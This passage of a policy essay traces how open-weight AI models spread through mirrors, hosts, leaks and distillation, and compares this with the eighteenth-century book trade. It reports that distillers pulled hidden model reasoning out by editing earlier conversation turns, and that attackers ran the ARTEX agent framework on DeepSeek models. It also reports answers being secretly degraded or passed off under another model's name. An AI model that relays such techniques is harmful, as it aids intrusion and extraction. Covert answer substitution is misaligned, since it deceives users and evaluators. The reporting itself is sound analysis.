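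## How do foreign open-weight models reach users, and have they weakened any rule?

### From the developer to the download

The Beijing company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model in mid-July 2026 and promised to publish the weights soon afterwards. The model's Hugging Face page, *Kimi-K3* (Moonshot AI, 2026), carried a countdown to 27 July that officials in any country could have read. About seven hours before the release, 1,821 people had asked for an email alert. *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026) reports that the company published the weights on 27 July.

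Moonshot also published a technical report and some of the software needed to run Kimi K3 across many machines, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. It then released the weights for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

Hugging Face, an American company, runs the main site where developers share open-weight models. The company can tell users apart in its internal logs, but the public sees only download totals. To find out who had downloaded a model, a regulator would have to get the logs from the company, and they would not show what each person did with the file.

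### Mirrors and compressed versions

China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023, so users there rely on mirrors (other sites that carry the same files) or on ModelScope, a similar site run by Alibaba. Copies on these sites would stay up if Hugging Face removed a model, and Hugging Face's totals don't include downloads from them.

Many people also download a compressed version, which stores each weight less precisely to make the file smaller. Moonshot itself compressed K3. The model's 2.8 trillion weights take up roughly 1.4 terabytes at about four bits each, compared with 5.6 terabytes at sixteen bits, a common format. Even the compressed file needs a server with many specialised chips, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*.

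For smaller models, other groups usually do the compressing and publish the result under their own names. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that three such groups accounted for over 22 per cent of recent downloads from Hugging Face. An official who searched only for the original developer's name could miss these copies. The site's records often omit which model a copy came from, and the researchers paid trained annotators to fill in such details.

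### Hosts and finished products

Few users can run K3 themselves, so most will depend on a host. Moonshot's licence lets other companies offer the model, and the American company Fireworks AI advertises it in *Kimi K3 on Fireworks*. Many American businesses prefer an American host to the Chinese developer's own service because their data stays in the United States, according to NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026). One San Francisco host, Featherless, offers about 30,000 models.

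A host is the easiest private company to regulate on the route from developer to user. It has an address, customers and payment records, and local courts can order it to hand over those records. Its nearest equivalent in the book trade was the Lyon dealer Barret, who cleared the STN's crates. Unlike Barret's work, hosting a Chinese model is legal in the United States.

In the last step, a company builds the model into a product. In the best-documented example, the American software company Cursor adapted an older Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, for its coding assistant, Composer 2.

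| Step | Example | What a regulator can see |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Moonshot's page on Hugging Face | The files and their terms, immediately |
| Download | Hugging Face | Totals; individual users only with the company's logs |
| Mirror | ModelScope | The page, if it is public, but not who used it |
| Compressed version | A copy from a volunteer group | The file, though perhaps not its origin |
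| Hosting | Fireworks AI | Customers and payments, through a legal demand |
| Finished product | Composer 2 | What the seller discloses or an investigation finds |
| Private copy | A company's own servers | Almost nothing without access to the servers |

French inspectors had their best chance of catching banned books at the border, where every wholesale crate was supposed to stop. With foreign open-weight models, officials can easily watch the release and can investigate a host, but they have little hope of tracking each copy in between.

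### Who supplies the models, and how many people use them

Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models. DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen), Moonshot and Z.ai are the best known, and MiniMax, Xiaomi and Tencent have also gained users this year. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* stresses this diversity and notes that licence terms vary. An import ban that named only DeepSeek would leave plenty of alternatives.

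Longpre and colleagues made the most careful count of downloads. Some of them work at Hugging Face, and they had its complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. They also excluded downloads of models more than a year old, because outdated software keeps fetching some early models that no one is using.

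For models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1 per cent of downloads and American developers 15.8 per cent, the first time China had come out ahead. Most downloads were of models credited to neither country's developers. Unaffiliated individuals had 33.8 per cent and international or online groups 23.8 per cent. Many of them republish models that Chinese or American companies trained, and the count credits the republisher, so both countries' shares are probably too low.

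These figures cover every kind of model on the site, including ones that sort images or recognise speech. The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million weights, and K3 has almost 7,000 times as many. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, because Fireworks could serve thousands of customers from one copy, while a hobbyist might try a model once and delete it. The STN's accounts are similarly limited, because a sale to a wholesaler such as Gosse is little evidence of where the books ended up.

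Another measure is the number of new models that developers make by adapting an existing one. Alibaba's Qwen was the base for 1 per cent of these adapted models in January 2024 and 69 per cent in February 2026. The figures come from the ATOM report, as quoted in Huxiu's *从1%到69%，美国AI对中国开源模型的依赖有多深？* (2026), which summarises an essay by the investment firm Sequoia. Huxiu's opening summary instead gives 69 per cent as the Chinese share of *American* adaptations, which is a different claim. Publishing an adapted model takes little effort, so many of them may have hardly any users.

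Paid use is harder to measure. OpenRouter, a service through which businesses can reach many models, told NPR that DeepSeek's share of its traffic had risen from about 9 per cent in January 2026 to nearly 20 per cent by July. Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter's data but decided against it because they judged its users and selection of models too limited, and its figures skewed towards models that are hard to reach any other way. They also cite earlier research in which closed models had 80 per cent of usage and 95 per cent of revenue.

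### The "80 per cent of start-ups"

Estimates by Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, imply that 16 to 24 per cent of American start-ups use Chinese models. The most repeated figure, 80 per cent, comes from a remark he made to *The Economist* in 2025, but he meant only start-ups that pitch to his firm and use open models. He later estimated that 20 to 30 per cent of start-ups use open models, and 80 per cent of that share gives the lower range.

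In Mint's op-ed *To beat China, embrace open-source AI*, Casado's colleagues later widened his estimate to cover "developers worldwide who use open-source AI tools". They added that Chinese open models reached 30 per cent of "all AI usage" in some weeks of last year. That figure comes from a study of OpenRouter's traffic, where the average over the year was about 13 per cent. Both claims support a policy the firm favours, and neither is a measurement of the whole market.

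There is good evidence that some businesses have switched completely to foreign open-weight models. Flo Crivello, who runs the San Francisco start-up Lindy, told NPR that his company was spending more on Anthropic's models than on its payroll of over two dozen people. In June 2026 he announced that it had moved all its traffic to DeepSeek-V4, which was ten times cheaper. Airbnb's chief executive has said that his company relied on Qwen.

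### How far behind are they?

The research organisation Epoch AI compares the best open-weight models with the best closed ones using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. It found that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, or about 8 points, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found a lag of three months, or 7 points. The difference between the two analyses is too small to show that open models are falling further behind.

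The lag varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates the four-month result to 29 May and reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks and warned against applying that result beyond what it had tested. The experts NPR consulted put Chinese models six to twelve months behind.

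Public benchmarks may make open models look better than they are, because a developer can train for the kinds of questions in a well-known test and the model may do worse on unfamiliar work. Some hosts also run a poorly configured or heavily compressed copy of a model, and a tester who uses that copy will underestimate the original, though this error is smaller.

How close K3 comes to the best closed models depends on the test. On Moonshot's own benchmarks, it came close to Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and beat them on a few. Fable 5 had come out less than seven weeks before the K3 weights. But The Decoder reports that an independent British test found K3 far behind the best closed models in cyber abilities, and that K3 was also weak in mathematics.

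A lag of a few months hardly matters to someone who wants to sort email cheaply. Eugene Cheah, the founder of Featherless, told NPR that many open-source AI groups are content to stay one generation behind. An attacker who wants an ability that only the newest closed models have would have to wait for an open model to match it, perhaps for longer than the average lag.

### Cursor and Kimi

Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026 as its own model and didn't mention Moonshot's Kimi in the announcement. After users spotted references to Kimi, the company confirmed the connection, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used to make the finished model.

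The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) states that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5. The team chose K2.5 after comparing possible base models on coding knowledge and on how well they predicted the company's own code. It then trained the model further, first on a large collection of data, mostly code, and then on coding tasks in simulated Cursor sessions, rewarding good solutions. The further training was substantial, and Composer 2 is a different model from the one Moonshot published. Without K2.5, though, Cursor would have needed another base model or the means to train one from scratch.

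In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used the model through Fireworks "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". Cursor had therefore used Kimi, as reported, but had not stolen it.

It is less clear whether Cursor should have named Kimi in the product. According to Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the K2.5 licence requires attribution from businesses with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. In November 2025, Cursor had announced annualised revenue of over $1 billion, or more than $80 million a month. That is well over the threshold, so the licence would have required attribution unless Cursor's partnership with Moonshot had separate terms.

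Cursor kept the same approach after the embarrassment. In May it released Composer 2.5, which was built on the same Kimi model, with Cursor's own training now accounting for 85 per cent of the computing, according to *Model Drop* (2026).

### Is this a false imprint?

The closest parallel is the Geneva Bible that was printed in Amsterdam but carried the name of the queen's printer in London. In both cases, a foreign product looked domestic to the buyer.

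Cursor's announcement left out its use of a Chinese model, whereas the Amsterdam Bibles carried a false statement. Using the model broke no American rule, so Cursor, unlike the English booksellers, had no reason to fear a search. It may have wanted credit for its own work, or to avoid awkward questions. NPR found that many companies prefer not to publicise their use of Chinese models because of political sensitivities.

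That could change if Congress passes either of the bills on Chinese models in government. A supplier who hid a model's origin to keep a federal contract would then be doing much the same as the Bible sellers. Curious users and careless labels exposed Composer 2's origin within days, but a more careful supplier might keep the secret for longer.

Publishing a model's weights makes it harder to hide which model it was built on. Zhou's *Chinese Open Models Are Becoming the Practical Choice for AI Builders* describes Rio 3.5, a model from Rio de Janeiro's city government, as an odd enough release to attract developers' attention. Anyone could download it and compare its weights with those of the Alibaba model it was built on. Customers of a closed product like Composer 2 can only infer its base model from its behaviour and the occasional stray label.

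### American models in China

A Chinese company has also relabelled American work. In 2023 the Beijing start-up 01.AI released its model Yi-34B, and developers soon noticed that it used the design of Meta's Llama with two components renamed. The company had borrowed the design but not the weights, which it said it had trained itself. It later restored Meta's names.

Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the army's main research academy, had adapted an early Llama model to gather and process military intelligence. The researchers ignored Meta's terms, which Meta had no practical way to enforce in China, but they did not evade any American government licensing rule, because none covered published weights.

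The Chinese government sees a risk in what people might learn from American models. The filing rule covers companies that offer such a model to the public, but someone who downloads a copy from a mirror and runs it at home can ask about the Tiananmen Square massacre without going through a provider. People in China may well do this, but nobody has published a reliable count of how many.

### R1 1776

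In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a modified version of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The original refused many questions on topics that are politically sensitive in China or answered them with the government's position. Perplexity said that human experts identified about 300 such topics. The company then gathered some 40,000 prompts on them in several languages, wrote or collected factual answers, and trained the model on these prompts and answers. It named the new version R1 1776, after the year of American independence, and published the weights.

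Perplexity advertised the model's origin and the alteration, whereas a false imprint concealed a book's origin. The release also reversed the usual direction of the offshore trade. In the eighteenth century, a French text might be printed abroad because the censor would not pass it. R1 was made under Chinese content rules, and some of the censorship remained in the model when it reached readers in countries without such rules. Perplexity, an American company, lawfully removed it for those readers without asking anyone's permission.

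R1 1776 could in principle return to China through a mirror, which would make it much more like the Swiss reprints. The number of people in China who have used it is unknown.

Compressing a model can also bring back refusals that its publisher removed. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes a systematic search for subjects that models would not discuss. The removal held up well in the uncompressed version of a smaller R1 1776 model, but a compressed copy again refused questions in line with the Chinese government's position. Someone who downloads a repackaged copy may therefore find that it refuses different questions than the version the publisher tested.

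### The attacks in 14 countries

The most serious reported misuse came in October 2026. The security company CrowdStrike said that a hacking group it calls Vapor Panda, which it links to China, had used AI to attack more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries and telecoms companies. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* adds that 19 of the targets were based in the United States.

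The group used a program called ARTEX, which gives a language model hacking tools and divides an intrusion among several AI agents. A human operator chose the targets and stepped in with instructions in Chinese. The agents ran mostly on a DeepSeek model but also used a commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026).

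In its report, CrowdStrike confirmed that attackers were active inside nine organisations after breaking in. The company told CyberScoop that about 140 targets were compromised, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), but that total includes cases where it had only moderate confidence that the attackers had succeeded. CrowdStrike also said that ARTEX could issue over 1,500 commands an hour, compared with up to 40 for a person at a keyboard.

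This was real harm involving a model from a developer that publishes its weights, but it is weak evidence about foreign open-weight supply. The published accounts don't establish whether the attackers downloaded the weights or paid for DeepSeek's own service. If they used the service, they could have done the same even if DeepSeek had never released the weights. And if the group works from China, as CrowdStrike's label suggests, DeepSeek was a domestic supplier and the attackers weren't getting round any restriction on importing its model.

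They may not have needed DeepSeek either. The program's documentation suggests that it also works with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-backed group had used the company's Claude model against about thirty organisations. Anthropic could study what the attackers were doing and close their accounts, but nobody can do that to a group that runs downloaded weights on its own machines. This is the main way open weights could make such attacks worse.

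ARTEX itself was open-source software. Its developer withdrew the code in October because of the misuse, but copies were already circulating and a commercial edition was on sale.

### Has any rule been weakened?

Most of the use described here is lawful. Lindy left Anthropic because of the price, not because a rule restricted its use of American models. Its choice was commercial, much like a Lyon bookseller's preference for a cheap Swiss reprint. High adoption figures are therefore weak evidence that foreign models are defeating national rules.

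Hacking a foreign ministry is illegal whichever model the attacker uses. The Vapor Panda case would be evidence of a weakened AI rule only if the rule had kept a similar ability from the attackers and an open-weight model had then given it to them.

Open weights did not weaken Italy's January 2025 order on DeepSeek, because Italians who run the company's model outside its own service keep their data from the company, as the regulator wanted. The bans on DeepSeek in Australian, Taiwanese and American government offices could be weaker than they look if officials use products that contain an undisclosed DeepSeek model. Composer 2 shows how that might happen, but it contains a model from Moonshot rather than DeepSeek, and no agency has been reported to have broken a ban by using it.

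The American directive of June 2026 is a better test, because it kept foreigners from using two closed models for about two and a half weeks. By Anthropic's account, an open-weight model, Kimi K2.7, could already reproduce the finding that prompted the order. But K3, the open-weight model with the best claim to match Fable in general, became available only after the controls were lifted, and it did badly in the British test of cyber ability, the American government's main concern. Foreign users had substitutes for most of what they did with Fable, but not for everything the directive withheld.

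The EU AI Act contains the rule most likely to have been weakened already. It presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations are subject to heavier duties. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per weight in use for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. K3 uses 104 billion weights at a time, so it would exceed the threshold at about 16 trillion tokens. Digital Applied reports that the older K2.5 was trained on 15.5 trillion, so the duties would presumptively apply to K3 if Moonshot trained it on only slightly more data.

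If K3 is above the threshold, Moonshot must meet those duties. There is no public evidence that it has met them or refused to. Whether or not Moonshot complied, European hosts could get the model from Hugging Face, and Europeans could download it on the day of its release.

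## How do leaked weights and distilled copies differ from an open release?

Moonshot chose to publish Kimi K3, but a model can also spread when its developer wants to keep it closed. Weights are leaked when someone steals the file or passes it on without the developer's consent. Someone without access to the weights can instead use distillation to produce a different model with some of the same abilities.

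### LLaMA, March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and Meta approved them case by case. On 3 March someone posted a download link on the anonymous forum 4chan, and CyberScoop reported that copies spread quickly by torrent. People who download a torrent also pass pieces of the file to others, so there is no central server to shut down. One user asked Meta to add a torrent link to its code page.

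The leaker was most likely someone Meta had given early access, according to Futurism's *Loose Lips*. A researcher, Matthew Di Ferrante, told The Verge that he had compared the leaked files with Meta's official ones and that they matched. Meta did not deny the leak and kept sharing the model with approved researchers.

The AI researcher Stella Biderman said in Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* that most people could not run the largest version of LLaMA, so hardware looked like the main obstacle at first. But within about a week of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that ran a compressed copy of the smallest version on a laptop.

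Meta sent takedown notices to GitHub and other sites, but the notices could only get pages removed, not the torrent. In June two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to ask how the company had assessed the risks. In July Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use. The leak may have made that decision easier, but there is no good evidence that it was the cause.

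### Mistral, January 2024

In late January 2024 an anonymous user put a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and people on 4chan shared the link. Testers noticed that its answers closely resembled those of a closed model from the French company Mistral. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. It was an older model that Mistral had built on Llama 2, and the company had compressed and watermarked the customer's copy. Mensch suggested on the Hugging Face page that the user might credit Mistral, but he did not demand the model's removal.

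A watermark can help a developer find out which customer leaked a file, but it does nothing to stop the file from spreading.

### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

No leak or theft of a frontier model's weights in 2025 or 2026 has been publicly confirmed. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because an intelligence service that stole a model would probably use it quietly, and the developer might never find out.

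One reason for the lack of public leaks may be that fewer outsiders now hold the files. Meta and Mistral had both given weights to outsiders. The developers of the best closed models mostly sell access through servers that they or a large cloud company control. They can also limit how fast data leaves those servers, so that copying a file of a terabyte or more takes long enough for someone to notice.

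These defences have limits. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it described its security measures as protecting the weights against non-state threats. A well-funded foreign intelligence service is much harder to stop.

In the book trade, the closest parallel to a leak is a manuscript or set of proof sheets that reaches a foreign printer, like the sheets of the *Questions* that Voltaire promised the STN. But the STN would still have had to set the type, buy the paper and print nine volumes, and it had good reason to keep the sheets from other pirates. Whoever posted the LLaMA link made a trained model available to everyone at once, including people who could never have trained one themselves.

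### What distillation copies

A Stanford team gave an early public demonstration of distillation in March 2023. The researchers had an OpenAI model write 52,000 examples of instructions and responses, then trained the smallest LLaMA model on them. The resulting model, Alpaca, followed instructions far better than the original LLaMA, and the project cost less than $600.

The distiller sends many prompts to one model, called the teacher, and saves its responses. A second model, the student, then predicts each response one word at a time, and training adjusts its weights to make the teacher's words more probable. With enough varied examples, the student gets better even at questions that nobody asked the teacher. The teacher can also grade the student's answers so that training can reward the good ones.

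The most valuable material is the reasoning that the teacher writes out before it answers. The answer to a hard problem may be a single number, but the reasoning shows how to reach it. American developers therefore try to hide the full reasoning from users.

The student does not get the teacher's weights, code or training data, or the filters and account checks that run on the developer's servers. It may learn some of the teacher's refusals, but only if the distiller leaves them in the student's training data. It must also already be a capable model to learn much from the hardest examples.

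A distilled model can pick up dangerous abilities even from harmless examples. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the company's own research, which found that models distilled from a frontier model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the collected exchanges contained little on those subjects. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* similarly warns that ordinary coding help may teach a student model skills that are also useful in cyberattacks.

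### The accusations of 2026

In January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, and it repeated the accusation in a letter to a congressional committee on 12 February 2026. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories used resellers that ran large networks of false accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

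In September Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies and gave much larger numbers for some of them.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

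The totals cover different periods, so they understate some companies' activity relative to others. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day and Alibaba about 1.6 million. The other two companies were SenseTime, which bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax, which Anthropic says set up its own reseller behind a shell company.

Anthropic says that Moonshot also used Claude to answer its own customers, secretly forwarding almost 300,000 of their requests in ten days and presenting the answers as Kimi's. That is closer to a false imprint than to piracy, although Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges to train its models.

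Anthropic traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, technical infrastructure and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It published descriptions and totals but not the underlying logs, so outsiders can't check the attributions. The totals measure how much the companies collected but don't establish how much their models improved.

Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, backed the accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six companies, called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, and said the Chinese government probably knew about it.

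Some of the details are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies list the American models they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, long after DeepSeek first released R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models, but their dates would still be wrong.

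They also say that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable was available for only about 30 days before Moonshot published K3's weights. That is long enough to collect data for a late stage of training, but too short for Fable to have contributed to most of K3's development. Anthropic's September account mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos-class models, and it says Zhipu tried to distill Fable but gave up.

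### The replies

China's commerce ministry denied the allegations and said that the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* China also threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to hold back its AI industry. Moonshot had already denied that K3 came from distillation.

At least one American company has distilled a Chinese model. Thinking Machines used data generated by Kimi K2.5 in an early stage of fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *To Distill, or Not to Distill?* Sequoia says this was legal, whereas American developers forbid equivalent use of GPT or Claude. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports the American complaints alongside critics' charge that American companies trained their own models on other people's work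 without permission. The criticism is fair as a point about consistency, but it doesn't answer the claims about false accounts and stolen payment cards.

Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much they have relied on distillation. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* makes this point about Kimi. Sequoia's estimate seems more plausible than the agencies' because Chinese laboratories have strong researchers and good models of their own, and distillation shortens the expensive last stage of turning a strong model into one near the frontier.

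### The countermeasures

Anthropic claimed in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) that new methods had cut the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99 per cent. It had concentrated on protecting Claude's reasoning.

Software built on Claude receives the model's reasoning in encrypted form and sends it back with the next request so that Claude can continue its work. Distillers had found that they could get Claude to reveal the hidden text by editing the earlier conversation. Anthropic's servers now reject a request if the earlier conversation has changed. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says the rule covers only accounts created since 31 August on several models, but all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

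Anthropic also tries to recognise extraction attempts with a two-stage filter, which it says wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1 per cent of requests. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts and now charges for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive. Anthropic says these measures have led it to turn away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. Honest developers have also had to change software that edits long conversations.

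Anthropic measured the reported reduction itself, and KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* notes that nobody has independently audited it. Extraction from Claude could also fall without reducing distillation overall. Zhipu's staff, frustrated by Fable's safeguards, switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model because they thought these were less protected. Laboratories can also buy saved conversations from third parties, which Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes as hard to prevent.

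OpenAI reports an even larger improvement. In its internal test, automated attackers recovered hidden reasoning in 54.0 per cent of attempts on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent of attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra. Real distillers may find methods the test did not include.

Developers could also secretly give suspected distillers worse answers. The American agencies recommend this, as well as moving suspects to a weaker model without telling them, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). WinBuzzer (2026) reports that Anthropic had already tried secretly altering answers on Fable 5, but apologised in June after researchers objected that this could distort their evaluations of the model. Anthropic promised to switch suspected distillers visibly to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Customers wrongly suspected of distilling may never notice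 that their answers are subtly worse, so they may not know to complain as they could if they were blocked.

### Is distillation piracy?

Distillation resembles a cheap Swiss reprint in its economics. The original producer pays for the expensive work, and a foreign rival sells something similar for less. The Paris publishers who asked the ministry for help against the Swiss had a commercial reason to exaggerate, and so do OpenAI and Anthropic when they complain about distillation.

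A distilled model may be worse than its teacher at some tasks and better at others, and it may answer questions that its teacher refuses, whereas a pirated edition of the *Encyclopédie* contained the same articles as the original. The legal position also differs. A Paris publisher held a royal privilege over the text, while Anthropic's complaint rests mainly on its terms of service and the fraud used to get round them. American copyright law generally doesn't protect text written by a machine alone.

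A Swiss printer needed only one copy of a Paris publisher's book, which he could buy from any shop, and the publisher could not make that copy harder to reprint. A distiller usually has to query the developer's servers millions of times, so the developer has many chances to notice and interfere.

### What a licence on release can do

Requiring a licence for public release would not have stopped the LLaMA leak. Meta wasn't planning to release those weights to the public, so it would not have needed to apply, and the leaker was unlikely to seek permission. The leak also didn't require a foreign developer. A rule requiring companies to store weights securely and get permission before sharing them with any outsider could have reduced the number of people able to leak them. After a leak, a government has no more power over the copies than after an open release.

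Whether a model can be distilled depends mainly on who can use it. Once customers can send questions to a closed model, a foreign developer can train a rival on its answers, even if the model has passed every official test. A licence that delays the model's launch also delays distillation, and the state could make identity checks a condition of approval. Keeping a model from the general public seems to work better. By September, Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which only selected users could reach. Restricting most commercial models this way would mean giving up most of their customers.

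The Senate defence bill would ban the Defense Department from using Chinese models or models substantially derived from them through distillation, as Zhou explains. An American model such as Inkling could fall under the ban, depending on how officials interpret "substantially", though they might struggle to prove where a model's training data came from.

None of these rules would recall a distilled model that a foreign company had already published. Anthropic says that Zhipu distilled the cyber abilities of leading American models while developing GLM-5.3. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that a US government testing centre judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Anyone who wants those abilities can now download the model without opening an account with an American developer.

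## What changes when the copied thing is a file?

An eighteenth-century printer could start a book for little money, but he had to pay for every copy and get each one across a border. The developer of a large AI model spends nearly all of its money before the first copy exists. After that, copying and moving the model costs almost nothing, and whoever runs it bears the main expense.

| Stage | Printed book | Published model |
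|---|---|---|
| Making the first copy | A few hundred livres, within reach of dozens of printers | Millions of dollars, within reach of a few companies |
| Each further copy | About 13 sous for a 320-page volume | Almost nothing |
| Transport | Weeks or months by wagon or ship | Hours by download |
| Detection | An inspector can open the crate | Anyone can see the release, but hardly anyone can see private copies |
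| Recall | Possible while one person holds the edition | Impossible once other people have the file |
| Use | Free after purchase | Needs hardware and power for as long as it runs |
| Replacement by something newer | A popular text can sell for decades | Better models appear within months |

### Making and copying

If a 320-page volume was printed on twenty sheets, an edition of 1,000 copies needed 20,000 sheets, or forty reams. At the Swiss price of 8 livres a ream, the paper cost 320 livres. Paper made up half or more of the production cost, so the edition cost at most about 640 livres, or 13 sous a copy (20 sous made a livre). That fits the Swiss selling price of 15 to 20 sous for the same number of sheets. For a second thousand copies, the printer could have skipped the typesetting but would have had to buy another forty reams.

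Training a model at the threshold in the EU AI Act takes 10²⁵ calculations. The H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a well-run job might achieve 40 per cent of that. The run would take 7 million chip-hours, or about a month on 10,000 chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) gives a price of $2.35 an hour for an H100 on a one-year contract in March 2026, so renting the chips would cost around $16 million. Failed runs, experiments, data and salaries would add a great deal to that, and the developer would first have to find 10,000 chips.

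Far fewer organizations can make an open-weight model than could reprint a book. In 1771, more than twenty presses in Geneva were working on a single reprint of the *Encyclopédie*. Seven Chinese companies make most of the best-known open-weight models.

This helps a regulator less than it might seem, because one developer can supply the whole world with a single release. If a state persuaded six of the seven companies to stop publishing, its residents would still have a good free model. A printer who produced 1,000 copies, by contrast, could serve only 1,000 buyers, so closing a press reduced the supply, at least until another printer took over the work.

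Further copies are almost free. CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power, charges between 1.25 and 6 cents a month to store a gigabyte and nothing to transfer it. A 500-gigabyte model would cost $6 to $30 a month to keep, and its owner could send it to a thousand people at no extra charge from CoreWeave. The developer also can't be left with unsold stock.

### Transport and detection

Rigaud waited more than three months for his first volumes to get from Neuchâtel to Montpellier. A 500-gigabyte file downloads in a little over an hour at one gigabit per second, or in about eleven hours on an ordinary home connection of 100 megabits per second. It also fits on a pocket-sized portable drive.

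The copy also arrives undamaged, unlike some of Rigaud's volumes. Someone who downloads a model can calculate a file's hash, a short number derived from its contents, and compare it with the one on the developer's page. If a single weight has changed, the two almost certainly won't match. Hyperstack, which also rents out accelerators, describes a simpler check in its tutorial on Kimi K3. A script reads the list of files on Hugging Face and adds up the bytes that have arrived on each machine.

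A user can therefore take a model from a stranger, provided the fingerprint comes from a trustworthy source. A bookseller had to rely on the publisher's reputation. But compressing a model changes the file and therefore its fingerprint, so anyone who downloads a stranger's compressed version still has to trust the person who made it.

A downloaded file doesn't pass through a border post where an official can inspect it. An internet provider can see that a customer is downloading a lot of data from Hugging Face, but the connection is encrypted, so the provider can't easily tell which files they are. A government can block the whole site, as China does, but that also cuts off everything else on it. A model's release is much easier to notice than a new book's was. French ministers often heard of a libel through rumours, some of them false, whereas Moonshot announced K3's release date in advance.

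### Recall

Beaumarchais could destroy Morande's book because Morande still had every copy. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a government can no longer seize or buy every copy. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button".

Books could reach that point too, as Tyndale's Testament did once several Antwerp printers had it, but a government has less time to act against a file. The Testament took months to spread from one printer to another. Many people were waiting for K3 before its release, and a full download takes about three and a half hours on a fast connection, so by the end of the first day Moonshot probably could no longer have recalled it.

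The developer also loses the ability to correct a mistake in copies people have already downloaded. When Anthropic restored Fable in July 2026, its new filter applied to every user immediately. Moonshot could publish a safer version of K3, but it could not make anyone switch. Users can also alter the safeguards in their copies.

Nobody can take back an open-weight model after its release, so any safety assessment has to come first. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025 to run extra tests and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

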